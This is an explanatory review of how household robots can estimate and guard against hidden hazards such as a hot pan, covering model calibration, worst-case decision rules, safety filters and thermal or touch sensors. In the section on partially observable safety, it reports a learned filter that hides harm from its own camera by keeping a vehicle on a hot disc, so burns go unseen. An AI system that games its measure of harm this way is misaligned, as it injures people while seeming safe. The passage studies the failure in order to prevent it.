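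Some of the errors are underconfidence, which is less dangerous than overconfidence. NORA succeeded in 96% of the Object trials, so its average confidence could be at most four percentage points too high, and nearly all of its error there is underconfidence.

Confidence became more informative once the robot was moving. With OpenVLA, the calibration error fell sharply until about halfway through the task, then levelled off or rose again. The late rise occurs because the token probabilities describe the next movement rather than the task's chance of success. If the robot has already knocked over a bottle and the task can no longer succeed, the model can still assign a high probability to its next arm movement.

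Zollo and Zemel illustrated how a robot might use this pattern when putting a wine bottle on a rack. Their rule would stop the robot if its confidence was in the lowest tenth for that stage of the task and its gripper was within a few inches of an object. The rule would have stopped the robot before it touched the bottle in one trial that failed, but it would also have interrupted one that succeeded. Averaging uncertainty over a whole task can hide a brief spike just before a failure, so *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) uses the highest value from a sliding window instead.

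Waiting until the middle of the task helps less when the property is hidden. By then, a robot handling a pan has seen it from more angles and may know whether its grip will hold, but the extra images don't show how hot the pan is.

Zollo and Zemel also tested two remedies. A *prompt ensemble* averages the model's confidence across 20 rewordings of the instruction, while the robot still follows the original. This cut OpenVLA's calibration error from 0.088 to 0.053 on the Spatial suite and from 0.151 to 0.116 on Goal. It made little difference to the other three models, and MolmoAct's error rose very slightly.

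The other remedy adapts *Platt scaling*, which replaces a confidence c with

1 / (1 + e^−(αc + β)),

choosing α and β to fit the outcomes of past trials. Calibration error differed by up to a factor of two between the seven aspects of a movement, so Zollo and Zemel fitted a separate α and β for each one. This *action-wise* version consistently had a lower error than a single correction for the whole movement, by almost 20% in some cases.

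Neither rewording the request nor Platt scaling adds evidence about a pan's temperature. The model gets the same picture with each of the twenty wordings. Platt scaling could in principle learn from burns, but only if somebody recorded them as failures. The tests ran only in simulation, with models already fine-tuned on the same kinds of task. *VLAConf* (2026), a later calibration method for VLAs, includes experiments on real robots, but it too estimates whether the task will succeed.

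### Confidence that a VLM states

Someone can ask a VLM directly how likely a pan is to be hot, but early results were poor. In *Overconfidence is Key*, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) asked GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision to state their confidence about difficult images and found that both were overconfident most of the time.

Newer models still have trouble estimating ranges, the natural form for an answer about temperature. A model's 95% intervals, such as "between 25 and 40 °C", should contain the true value 95% of the time. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), no language model's intervals did so more than 44% of the time, and extra reasoning didn't reliably help. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test of data analysis, GPT-6 Astra's 95% intervals contained the true value 46% of the time. Neither test involved physical objects, but the results are a reason not to assume that a more capable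 model will state its uncertainty correctly.

A model's stated confidence may also depend little on the reasoning before it. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) had VLMs describe an image, reason to an answer and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers then replaced one part of this text, such as the description, with a different version and compared the ratings. With Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, changing the description left the confidence almost unchanged in about 40% of comparisons. With a version trained to be better calibrated, the figure was 82–90%.

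Yang and colleagues also hid the reasoning from the model before it gave its rating. Confidence fell a little as they hid more of the text, then rose again when they hid all of it. Expressions of doubt had no consistent effect either. After phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck", Qwen3-VL-4B's confidence changed by no more than 2 percentage points in 78.5% of cases.

Across ten sets of questions, the calibration training reduced the average calibration error from 0.432 to 0.116 and made the model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But Yang and colleagues argue that a model could get a low calibration error by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty, without examining its answer to the current question. Such a model could give a sensible confidence figure for pans in general and still give the same figure after its own description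 had mentioned steam. The study used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and mostly mathematical questions, so the results may differ for larger models judging kitchen scenes.

*How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) comes closest to testing models' confidence about a hidden property. It added increasingly dense simulated fog to 1,000 photographs and asked five small VLMs to identify a marked object from four options. When visibility fell to about two metres, the models did no better than the 25% accuracy expected from guessing. Four of the five still gave their chosen answer an average probability of 0.68 to 0.84. The fifth was underconfident even on clear images.

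The models did better when Fauzan and Surya added the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". They began to choose it at about the visibility where their accuracy collapsed, or slightly before. When the option was a plain "I don't know", one model kept answering at lower visibility. The wording of a question about a pan might therefore matter as much as the choice of model. But unlike a foggy image, a photograph of a hot pan can be perfectly sharp, with nothing to suggest that evidence is missing.

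### Tests on physical properties

No published study appears to have tested whether a model's probabilities are calibrated for heat, voltage, sharpness or flammability. Researchers have mostly measured the error in models' estimates of other properties.

*PhysGS* (2025) describes a system that uses GPT-5 to estimate an object's material, friction and density, and to give each answer a confidence between 0 and 1. The paper compares the estimates with real measurements but doesn't report how often the answers given with 90% confidence were right. Its friction test also covers only six points on six objects, far too few to measure calibration.

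Errors in a model's estimates can be large compared with the difference a robot needs to detect. In *PhysCaP* (2026), a robot has to find an empty can among full ones, and the empty can may be only 193 g lighter than the lightest full one. VLMs' weight estimates were wrong by 134.5 to 217.4 g on average, while the robot's own measurements were wrong by about 38 g. A VLM would therefore have had little basis for being confident about which can was empty.

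A model can misread the output of even a thermal camera, which does record temperature. *ThermEval* (2026) tests whether VLMs can read the colour scale beside a thermal image. Most modern models were almost perfect, but InternVL 3 (8B) often misplaced the decimal point, turning 33.5 into 335, and MiniCPM sometimes added 200 to the true value. Ordinary software can easily catch errors this large, for example by rejecting a reading of 335 °C for a pan on a cold hob.

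*PhysCoRe* (2026) describes a model whose confidence follows the evidence. The model estimates what a soft object is made of from how it moves, and gives a separate confidence for each region. When a robot arm prodded a rope, a towel and a plush toy, confidence started low everywhere and rose only in the regions the arm had deformed. Confidence about a hidden property should behave this way, but the experiment didn't test whether the confidence matched how often the model was right.

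### Rare hazards and unfamiliar homes

A model that gives every pan in a test a 0% chance of being hot will miss every hot pan. If 4% of the pans are hot, its calibration error is still 0.04, which is lower than MolmoAct's 0.046 on the Object tasks. The robot's average penalty is 8 if it hands over all the pans, compared with 3.3 if it checks them.

Overall accuracy can hide the same failure. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three open VLMs could classify 34,912 moments from recordings of mobile robots as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The danger was collision, and only 4.06% of the moments were unsafe. The most accurate configuration was right 73.4% of the time, but always answering "safe" would have been right 71.6% of the time. No configuration identified more than 1.06% of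 the unsafe moments. Qwen2.5-VL, the most accurate of the three models, was more confident on average when it was right than when it was wrong, so its confidence would have looked informative to anyone who didn't examine the unsafe moments separately.

Calibration is also hard to verify when hazards are rare. To be 95% sure that a group of pans is below the 1.2% threshold, someone would have to measure about 250 of them and find none hot. If the true figure is 1%, even 1,000 measurements may not be enough, since they could easily include anywhere from 4 to 16 hot pans. *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that fewer than 100 labelled examples are enough to calibrate VLMs that classify images. But if 1% of pans are hot, 100 examples contain one hot pan on average, and there is a 37% chance that they contain none.

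Measurements of a model's calibration may apply only to the homes where they were made. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* recommends that safety tests report calibration, but warns that trials without accidents support claims only about the conditions tested. Recognition often gets worse on new objects. In *Classification of Household Materials via Spectroscopy* (2018), a robot that identified materials from the light they reflect was 94.6% accurate, but its accuracy fell to 79.1% for objects absent from its training data. A robot that kept reporting 94.6% confidence in a new home, after a similar drop, would overstate its accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

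A model can recognise every object correctly and still be wrong about how likely it is to have a hidden property. Suppose the pans in two homes look the same, but 2% of those on the hob are hot in one home and 18% in the other, because the second family cooks more often. A model that receives only the image must give the same estimate for both. An estimate of 10% would be perfectly calibrated across the two homes combined, but too high for the first and too low for the second. Only information about each home, such as a record of when its hob was last on, can correct this.

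A robot can limit the damage by never letting the model's answer push p to zero. *Open-World Law-to-Action* (Mabrok, 2026) uses this approach for doors, drawers and lids. A VLM guesses at hidden features such as stops and catches, and the robot tests the guesses by touch. Each guess sets a starting probability, but the VLM cannot lower any possibility below a fixed minimum, called a *floor*, so a limited amount of evidence from touch can always overturn a wrong guess.

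The floor makes a large difference in the pan example. If a VLM assigns a 0.01% chance that the pan is hot, the robot hands it over without checking. Even if the robot did check and the sensor flagged the pan, Bayes' rule would raise p only to about 0.05%, and the robot would still hand it over. With a floor of 2%, the robot checks first, and a flag raises p to 8.8%, high enough for it to ask. But the robot then has to check every pan, including those that the model correctly classifies as cold with high confidence.

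Mabrok tested the method only in simulation. In kitchens it had not seen before, the robot completed 80% of its tasks when it started from the VLM's guesses and 98% when it knew every part in advance.

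## When should it assume the worst?

A model's estimate of p can be badly wrong, so a robot may do better to skip the estimate and assume the hazard is present until it has evidence otherwise. People already handle several hidden properties this way.

US workplace law requires workers to assume the worst about voltage. Under *Selection and use of work practices* (2022), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, they must treat a conductor as live even after the power is switched off, until somebody has also locked or tagged the switch. Until then, only people qualified for live work may touch the conductor, and they must use insulated tools and protective equipment.

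Workers follow a fixed order of steps before they stop treating equipment as live. They disconnect every source of power, discharge any dangerous capacitors, and lock and tag the switch. A qualified person then tries the controls to confirm that the equipment can't restart, and tests the exposed parts for voltage, including voltage that has leaked in from other circuits. Above 600 volts, they also check that the tester works immediately before and after using it. The lock matters as much as the test because the test shows only that the power is off at that moment, and the lock keeps it off afterwards.

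Laboratories have a similar rule for chemicals. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Hazardous Chemicals in Laboratories (Non-Mandatory Appendix); Technical Amendment* (2013), advice from the US workplace safety regulator, recommends assuming that a substance of unknown toxicity is toxic, and that a mixture is more toxic than its most toxic ingredient. The assumption no longer applies once there is reliable information about the substance. Glassware poses the same problem as the pan. The laboratory supplier Sigma-Aldrich warns that hot glass looks like cool glass, and recommends tongs or insulated gloves for hot beakers and flasks. The University of Vermont's *Safe Handling of Glassware* calls for insulated gloves with both hot and cold glass, so the wearer doesn't need to know which it is.

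People can follow these rules without estimating a probability. The rules work because gloves and locks are a small burden compared with a burn, a poisoning or an electrocution, and because people can drop the assumption once they have evidence against it. Without the voltage test, workers would have to treat even a wire that had been dead for years as live. The electrical rule also exempts minor hazards, so workers can leave parts below 50 volts switched on if doing so doesn't increase the risk of burns or explosions.

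### The worst-case rule

The formal version is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. If L(a, s) is the cost of action a when the true state is s, and S is the set of plausible states, the robot picks the action that achieves

min over a of (max over s in S of L(a, s)).

Economists and philosophers call this *maximin*, because with rewards instead of costs it maximises the minimum. With the costs from the pan example, the responses compare as follows:

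| Response | Cost if cold | Cost if hot | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act normally | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Check, then ask if flagged | 1 or 6 | 26 or 201 | 201 |
| Check, then protect if flagged | 1 or 4 | 4 or 201 | 201 |
| Ask | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Decline | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Protect | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the robot has a trivet, the worst-case rule always selects it. Minimising expected cost selects the trivet only when p is above 11.4%, but the two rules never differ by more than 3 per pan, the cost of using the trivet. Without a trivet, the worst-case rule makes the robot decline every time. At p = 0.5%, declining costs 20, while handing the pan over has an expected cost of 1. The worst-case rule therefore adds little cost when the robot has a low-cost protective action, but can be very wasteful when it doesn't.

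The table also shows that a robot that judges each option only by its worst outcome would never use the sensor. The sensor misses some hot pans, so checking has a worst-case loss of 201, which is higher than for not checking. Electricians avoid this problem by accepting a properly conducted test as proof that a wire is dead, even though no test is perfect.

A robot needs a similar standard for when a reading is good enough. If a trivet is available, the robot should hand the pan over normally only when the remaining chance that the pan is hot is below 1.5%, the break-even point between acting and protecting. A "not hot" reading from the example's sensor meets this standard in a kitchen where one pan in ten is hot, but not in one where half are.

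### Terrain that the designer forgot

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) builds worst-case reasoning into a robot's planning. In its example, an engineer writes a *reward function*, a formula that scores behaviour, for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. The formula gives points for reaching a target and favours dirt over grass. The robot then meets lava, which the engineer never considered. If it takes the formula literally, it may drive straight through, because the formula contains no meaningful score for lava.

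Their method has three steps:

1. The robot treats Alice's formula as evidence about what she wants, rather than as a complete statement of it. It assumes that she chose a formula that produces good behaviour in the places where she expected to use the robot.
2. It uses Bayes' rule to work out which other formulas she might have meant. Those places had no lava, so a formula that punishes lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignores it. The robot therefore can't rule out either.
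3. It samples a set of these possible formulas and chooses the route with the best worst-case score.

Suppose the direct route has four steps and crosses lava, while a detour has eight, and each step loses a point. Three sampled formulas give the lava a value of +5, 0 and −8. The direct route then scores 1, −4 or −12, and the detour scores −8 under all three. The direct route has the better average, −5, but its worst score is −12, so the robot takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose to plan for the worst case because planning for the average score gives the same result as planning with a single average formula, which discards what the robot has learned about its own uncertainty.

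They tested the method on simulated grid maps, training the robot without lava and then adding lava to 5% of the squares. The robot entered lava less often than one that followed the formula literally. The method also worked when the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square. It worked less well when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target. A household robot could lose evidence in the same way if its planner receives only the word "pan" from a vision system that detected something odd about the pan.

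Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If the designers score every action relative to staying put, staying put scores zero under every formula and beats any action that scores below zero under even one. A robot that is unsure of the formula therefore tends not to move. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results by comparing each action with the robot's typical behaviour in training, though they expected the best reference point to depend on the situation.

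They also acknowledge that the robot would avoid a pot of gold as readily as lava. In the example above, raising the +5 to +500 changes nothing, because the worst score is still −12. A later version, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the average score instead of using only the worst one. That robot also took very safe routes that earned much less reward while it was still unsure of the true formula.

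The lava in these experiments differs from a hidden property because the robot can detect that the square is unusual but doesn't know how bad it is, whereas a robot with a pan knows that burns are bad but not whether the pan is hot. The third step would work equally well with sampled temperatures, but the first two steps would not produce them, because Alice's kitchen had pans in it and a hot one would not look new.

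### Filters that treat the unfamiliar as unsafe

A *safety filter* checks each action a robot's controller proposes and replaces any that it predicts will cause harm with a *fallback action*. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) extended such a filter to situations that its training data doesn't cover.

The filter relies on a *world model*, which predicts what will happen after each action. Seo and colleagues trained theirs on recordings with visible failures labelled, such as a fallen tower. From its predictions, the filter calculates how close the robot would come to failure even if it took the best possible actions from then on. But a world model can make nonsensical predictions in situations it has never encountered. When a simulated car drove into a danger zone that was missing from the training data, the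 model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place, so the filter would have let it continue.

To catch such predictions, Seo and colleagues trained several extra models on the same data to predict the next state. These tend to agree where they have seen similar examples and to disagree where they have not. Seo and colleagues then used *conformal prediction*, a method that sets a threshold from past cases, to choose a level of disagreement that familiar situations rarely exceed. The filter counts anything above that level as a failure, just like a fallen tower. In their notation, the safety margin of a state is

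min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where ℓ(z) is the margin against known failures, u is the disagreement, ε is the threshold and κ is a positive scaling factor. Because the formula takes the smaller of the two terms, a state that looks harmless still counts as unsafe if the models disagree about it too much. The filter also steers away early from actions that would lead to such states.

In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each version of the filter faced 1,000 starting positions:

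| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known and unfamiliar | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Known and unfamiliar, cruder measure | 54% | 18% | 28% |

Treating anything unfamiliar as unsafe prevented a third of the failures that still occurred with the ordinary filter, and the robot also completed slightly more tasks. On a real arm playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 sequences of movements that had brought down the tower. Their filter prevented more collapses than the ordinary one.

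The results depend heavily on the threshold. In a simpler test with a simulated car, the filter correctly identified 95% of unsafe positions and 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe positions it identified to 43%, and lowering it by 0.3 reduced the share of safe ones to 85%. The conformal method guarantees that the filter will rarely flag familiar situations, but it can't guarantee that the filter will catch a given share of the dangerous ones, because nobody has examples of situations that are missing from the data.

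For hidden properties, the cruder measure in the last row is the most revealing. It combines uncertainty from a lack of training data with uncertainty from outcomes that vary even in familiar situations. Seo and colleagues removed the second kind because it made the filter too cautious, and they list its absence from their method as a limitation. Uncertainty about the pan's temperature is of this second kind. If the recordings contained thousands of pans and a quarter were hot, all the models would learn the same 25% probability and would not disagree, so the filter would treat a pan on the hob as familiar. The filter could protect a robot from a new appliance, but a designer would still have to add a rule about pans.

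### Which possibilities count?

A rule that assumes the worst plausible state depends on which states the designer lists as plausible. The pan table has two, hot and cold, but a cautious designer can always think of more. The trivet might slip and spill hot oil. The person might answer the robot's question wrongly. If the robot declines, the person might fetch the pan and get burnt.

If all of these dangers count, every response can end in a burn. The worst-case loss is then 203 for using the trivet, 205 for asking, 220 for declining and 200 for handing the pan over normally. The longer list of dangers has made the robot reckless, because the worst-case rule now selects handing the pan over normally. Every other response adds the loss from a precaution to the loss from the burn.

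The workplace rules avoid this by naming one hazard for one class of object. The electrical rule, for example, covers only voltage in exposed conductors. A robot's designers can also list specific hazards for each kind of object. They could include a hazard when its probability multiplied by its harm exceeds the burden of the precaution. If a trivet is available, heat belongs on the list for any kind of pan that is hot more than 1.5% of the time. This test still requires estimating probability, but the designers can do that once for each kind of object instead of relying on a model's guess about each pan.

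### When precautions conflict

Suppose a pan with a metal handle stands on a gas hob, and the only protection available is a folded cloth. The cloth protects a hand from heat, but it can catch fire if a burner behind the pan is lit, and the robot can't see that burner. A rule to treat the pan as hot and use the cloth would conflict with a rule to treat the burner as lit and keep the cloth away.

The formal worst-case rule does produce an answer, but for a poor reason, because it ignores probabilities. Suppose a burn is rated at 200 and a cloth fire at 400, with a 50% chance that the pan is hot and a 1% chance that the burner is lit. Under the rule, the robot would not use the cloth, because a fire is worse than a burn, even though the expected harm is 100 without the cloth and 4 with it. If the designers had rated the fire at 190, the robot would use the cloth, and at 200 the two options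 would rank equally.

It is better to choose an action that is safe in both cases, such as using steel tongs, which block the heat and don't burn, though they would be dangerous on a wire that might be live. The robot could also settle the easier question first. If it can see from the knobs that every burner is off, heat is the only remaining hazard and the cloth is safe to use.

Workplace rules involve such conflicts too. Employers must normally cut the power before anyone works on live parts, but the Code of Federal Regulations makes an exception where doing so would add to the danger, for example by stopping life support equipment, disabling an alarm or leaving an area dark. Workers then keep the power on and protect themselves with insulation and distance. For laboratory work, OSHA recommends gloves that resist the chemical but are thin enough to let the wearer handle things properly.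 Even cooling hot glass can be dangerous, because it may break on a cold or wet surface (LSU glassware instructions, 2022).

### Can precaution forbid everything?

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a general objection to the strong form of the *precautionary principle*, under which regulators should restrict an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to cause significant harm. He argues that this principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. It appears to offer guidance only when people look at some of the risks and ignore the rest.

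A robot's designers can easily overlook the harm that results when it does nothing. If they count only the harm the robot causes directly, declining a task always looks safe, even when it leaves a hot pan on the hob within a child's reach. The same happens if they measure harm against what would have happened had the robot stayed put.

A narrower version of the principle avoids much of this problem. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed it in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), drawing on John Rawls's conditions for using maximin. Sunstein explains in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) that, under this version, people should avoid the worst case when they have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they give up and would find the worst outcome unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. In his example, you choose between a gamble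 that pays $100 or gets you shot and one that pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second is better.

A pan with a trivet nearby meets these conditions well. The pan could realistically be hot, a burn can be severe, the model's estimate of p is unreliable, and using the trivet gives up very little. Without a trivet, assuming the worst would mean abandoning the task and might leave someone else to be burnt, so the case for it is much weaker.

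Sunstein considers the complaint that this version is trivial, since anyone would pay a dollar to avoid a catastrophe. That complaint is serious in regulation, where most precautions are expensive. It matters less in a kitchen, where many precautions cost about as much as a trivet and an obvious rule is still useful if it keeps the robot from relying on a bad estimate. But small precautions add up. Sunstein imagines a society that spends so much on eliminating possible catastrophes of unknown probability that it has nothing left for other severe harms that are 90% likely. A robot that guarded against every conceivable hazard of every object could similarly have no time left to deal with a pan that is obviously smoking.

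*There is no core to precaution* (2009), another critique, argues that real precautionary practices, such as those in navigation, vary too much to rank on a single scale from weak to strong. The workplace rules fit this view because they differ for each hazard. A household robot could likewise treat a bare wire as live until someone has locked off the supply and tested the wire, a pan on a hob as hot until a good enough reading shows otherwise, and an unlabelled liquid as flammable until someone identifies it.

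For cases where the precaution is neither cheap nor ruinous, Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, describes a rule between expected cost and the worst case. It gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability but still counts the good ones. In one version, the weight on the better outcome is the square of its probability. For a pan that is cold with probability 1 − p, the weight on the burn becomes

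1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²,

which is almost 2p when p is small. A robot with no sensor would then use the trivet when p is above about 0.75%, instead of 1.5%, but it would still hand the pan over normally at 0.1%, where the worst-case rule would not. Buchak also argues that anyone who chooses for other people without knowing their attitude to risk should presume that they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. A robot that hands a pan to a visitor is in that position, so it has a reason to use the lower threshold even if its owner would accept the higher one.

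## What can it find out for itself, and at what risk?

A robot that treats every pan as hot needs evidence before it can treat a particular pan as cool, and an ordinary camera seldom provides that evidence. *Safe-Night VLA* (2026) shows this with two identical bottles, one holding water at about 60 °C and the other at about 20 °C. They look the same in colour images but clearly different in images from a thermal camera, which records the infrared radiation that objects emit.

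Some experimental robots now carry thermal cameras. *ThermoAct* (2026) tests one such robot on safety tasks such as picking up an overheated battery and turning off a hot hair straightener. The humanoid robot in *Thermo-VLA* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) averaged 86% success across four tasks that depended on temperature, but only 58% when it had to compare three coffees (iced, slightly cool and hot) and put sugar in the right one. Because the system measures warmth relative to the background, and burn thresholds are absolute temperatures, it would need a further step to decide whether a metal handle is above 65 °C.

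### The wax experiment

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, measured what a robot loses when it can't see heat. A robot arm with a colour camera and a thermal camera held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax at or below 72 °C.

The researchers steered the arm through 180 lifts by remote control. They used the recordings to train two world models, one on colour images alone and one on both colour and thermal images. For both models, they labelled a moment unsafe when the thermal image showed an average wax temperature above 72 °C. They then trained a safety filter on each model's predictions. The robot's ordinary program held the pan on the hotplate, so the wax would overheat unless the filter overrode the program with a fallback action.

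The filter with thermal images lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the camera-only filter failed to lift it in 17 of 20. On average, the camera-only filter intervened at a lower wax temperature than the thermal filter, so late intervention doesn't explain the failures. The fallback action it had learned usually left the pan on the heat.

The world models' predictions suggest why. If a filter predicts overheating whether or not the arm lifts the pan, it has no basis for choosing the lift. In one recording of the arm lifting the pan, the camera-only model wrongly predicted that the lift would end in overheating. Across all the test sequences, it wrongly predicted an unsafe outcome 14.9% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the model with thermal images. When the two models' predictions differed, the one with thermal images was right about 94% of the time.

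### Avoiding the sight of failure

Kim and colleagues reproduced the problem in a simulation where they knew the exact temperature. A vehicle starts at rest on a hot disc and gets hotter while it stays there. It fails if its heat exceeds 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A thermal image shows the heat as brightness. In the colour image, the vehicle looks normal on the disc and looks burnt only after it has left.

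The filter with thermal images drove the vehicle off the disc before it overheated. The camera-only filter stopped the vehicle and kept it on the disc, where it overheated out of sight.

This follows from how the filter scores an action. The score is the worst safety margin that the filter expects from then on, assuming that it chooses the best actions afterwards:

Q(z, a) = min{r, max over a′ of Q(z′, a′)}.

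Here z is the model's internal summary of the situation, a is the action, r is the current safety margin (negative in a failure), and z′ and a′ are the next situation and action. In colour images, the margin doesn't appear to fall while the vehicle is on the disc, so staying scores well. Driving off sometimes reveals a burn that happened on the disc, so leaving scores badly, and the filter ends up preventing burns from being seen instead of preventing the burns themselves.

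When a hot pan scorches a wooden worktop, the mark becomes visible only when a household robot lifts the pan. A model trained on camera images may therefore associate lifting with scorching, and more recordings of the same kind would only strengthen the association.

### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

The wax robot has what Kim and colleagues call an *estimation gap*, because its camera can't show whether the situation is unsafe now. A robot with a *prediction gap* can recognise harm once it happens but can't foresee it. For example, a robot about to cut a wire would notice a spark, but can't tell from the image beforehand whether there will be one.

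To study prediction gaps, the researchers had the arm tilt an opaque bottle over a plate. The bottle was either empty or full of rice, and more than five spilled grains counted as a failure. One world model used only the camera, and the other also used a touch sensor on the gripper's finger. They trained both on 650 recordings, half of them with an empty bottle.

The arm then tilted a full bottle in 50 trials. The camera-only model had predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. The model with touch made that mistake only once.

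### How much does a sensor reveal?

Before building a filter, a designer can estimate how much a sensor reveals about a hazard. Kim and colleagues use *mutual information*, the average amount by which an observation reduces uncertainty:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where Y is whether the situation is unsafe and X is the observation. H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the answer is certain and highest when both answers are equally likely. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Dividing the mutual information by H(Y) gives the share of the uncertainty that the observation removes, from 0 to 1.

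A sensor can be useful even if it is less accurate than a robot would be without it. The sensor in the pan example misses 5% of hot pans and wrongly flags 20% of cold ones. If one pan in ten is hot, the entropy is 0.469 bits before a reading and 0.299 bits on average after it, so the sensor removes 36% of the uncertainty. Yet its accuracy is only 81.5%, while a robot that called every pan cold would be right 90% of the time.

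In the wax experiment, accuracy made the colour camera look better than it was:

| Observation | Wax: uncertainty removed | Wax: accuracy | Rice: uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 0.221 | 87.0% | 0.962 |
| Thermal camera (wax) or touch (rice) | 0.801 | 96.9% | 0.221 |
| Both sensors | 0.853 | 97.9% | 0.968 |

These figures are lower bounds, because the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's representation, and a better one might score higher. They also tested the wax classifier on only four of 40 recordings. The gap between 0.221 and 0.801 is still wide enough to show which camera the wax robot needs.

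A high score on this measure doesn't mean that a sensor can help the robot prevent a spill. The colour camera scores 0.962 on the rice task because it can see a spill already in progress. To detect a prediction gap, Kim and colleagues instead had each model predict 16 steps ahead and compared the predictions with what happened. The two rice models had almost the same overall score, but where they disagreed, the one with touch was right about 75% of the time. Unlike the value of information, mutual information also doesn't account for what the robot would do with the answer.

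### Two remedies and their cost in caution

The obvious remedy for an estimation gap is to install the missing sensor. Kim and colleagues also tested whether a thermal camera could help if the robot had it only during training. They gave a world model, their third, only colour images as input, but trained it to reconstruct both those and the matching thermal images. With the resulting filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials, compared with 15% of trials with the original camera-only filter.

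This training can't add information to a colour image. The third model removed 0.15 of the uncertainty, no better than before. It did predict the effects of actions better, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.943, compared with 0.899 for the original camera-only model and 0.986 for the model with thermal images. The third model had apparently learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it still couldn't estimate the wax's temperature.

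The robot therefore lifted the pan too early and at inconsistent temperatures. On the thermal camera's brightness scale, where overheating began at 0.75, the filter with a thermal camera intervened at 0.695 on average. The filter that had thermal images only in training intervened at 0.522, with nearly three times the spread. If brightness rises evenly across the camera's range of 57 to 77 °C, these averages are about 71 °C and 67 °C. Lifting the pan this early would frustrate someone trying to melt wax. The robot succeeded in all 20 trials, but so small a sample is consistent with a true success rate as low as 80%.

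For the prediction gap, the researchers left the world models alone and changed the threshold for stepping in. The robot could pour only if the predicted probability of a spill stayed below the threshold, and otherwise it stopped moving. They used conformal prediction on 50 earlier spills to choose a threshold that should let through at most about 12% of the movements that cause a spill. This came out at 2% for the camera-only model and 24% for the model with touch. They then ran 50 trials for each combination of bottle and model:

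| Bottle | Poured, camera only | Poured, camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 14% | 14% |
| Empty | 18% | 60% |

Both robots kept spills close to the target, but the camera-only robot did so by hardly ever pouring. The new threshold had not helped it to tell empty bottles from full ones, and it poured from empty bottles almost as rarely as from full ones. It blocked 82% of harmless pours, compared with 40% for the robot with touch. The 12% limit holds only if later trials resemble the 50 spills used to set the threshold.

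### Putting a check into the plan

A thermal camera won't help if the robot's plan doesn't include using it. Yuan and Holladay (2026), in *I Won't Know Until I Try*, make checks part of the plan through *preconditions*, facts that must hold before the robot may take an action. They use two facts for each hidden property, one for whether the robot has tested it and one for whether the test came out positive:

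| Status | "Checked" | "Is so" |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | No | No |
| Tested, positive | Yes | Yes |
| Tested, negative | Yes | No |

With only the "is so" fact, the planner couldn't distinguish an untested pan from one that had turned out to be hot, so it couldn't choose between testing the pan and making a different plan.

Suppose that handing over a pan has the precondition "is cool", and that only a temperature test can establish this. Every valid plan for the handover must then include the test, but the designers still have to think of the precondition. They also write the list of available tests, which keeps the planner from proposing one the robot can't perform.

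While planning, the system assumes that each test will have a positive result. To clear a table of movable objects, for example, it plans to push a mug to test whether it moves, then pick it up and place it on a mat. If the mug doesn't move, the robot drops the steps that depended on moving it, keeps the rest of the plan and works out the movements needed to resume it. It starts a new plan only if that fails. Assuming a positive result is safe for hazards as long as the robot always runs the test before the action that depends on it.

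Yuan and Holladay ran simulations in which a robot had to find out whether objects were movable, pens had ink, drawers would open and containers were empty. On the harder tasks, their system completed 75 of 80 trials, compared with 67 for a version that planned from scratch after every surprise. On the easier ones, the figures were 77 and 78. In trials that both versions completed, their system reduced the average time by the largest percentage on the hard container tasks, where it fell by 65%, from 367 to 128 seconds. These results show that replanning after a test can be fast, but not that testing makes a robot safer, because both versions ran the same tests and none of the four properties was a hazard.

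The system also treats every test result as correct. If the robot records "is cool" after one clear reading from the pan sensor, it ignores the chance that the sensor missed a hot pan. The planner in *Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning with Uncertainty and Risk Awareness* (Curtis, Matheos and colleagues, 2024) can use facts that include a probability, such as that an object is very likely to be within a certain distance of a point. A robot could likewise record "is cool" only when p is below 1.5%, the limit for doing without the trivet.

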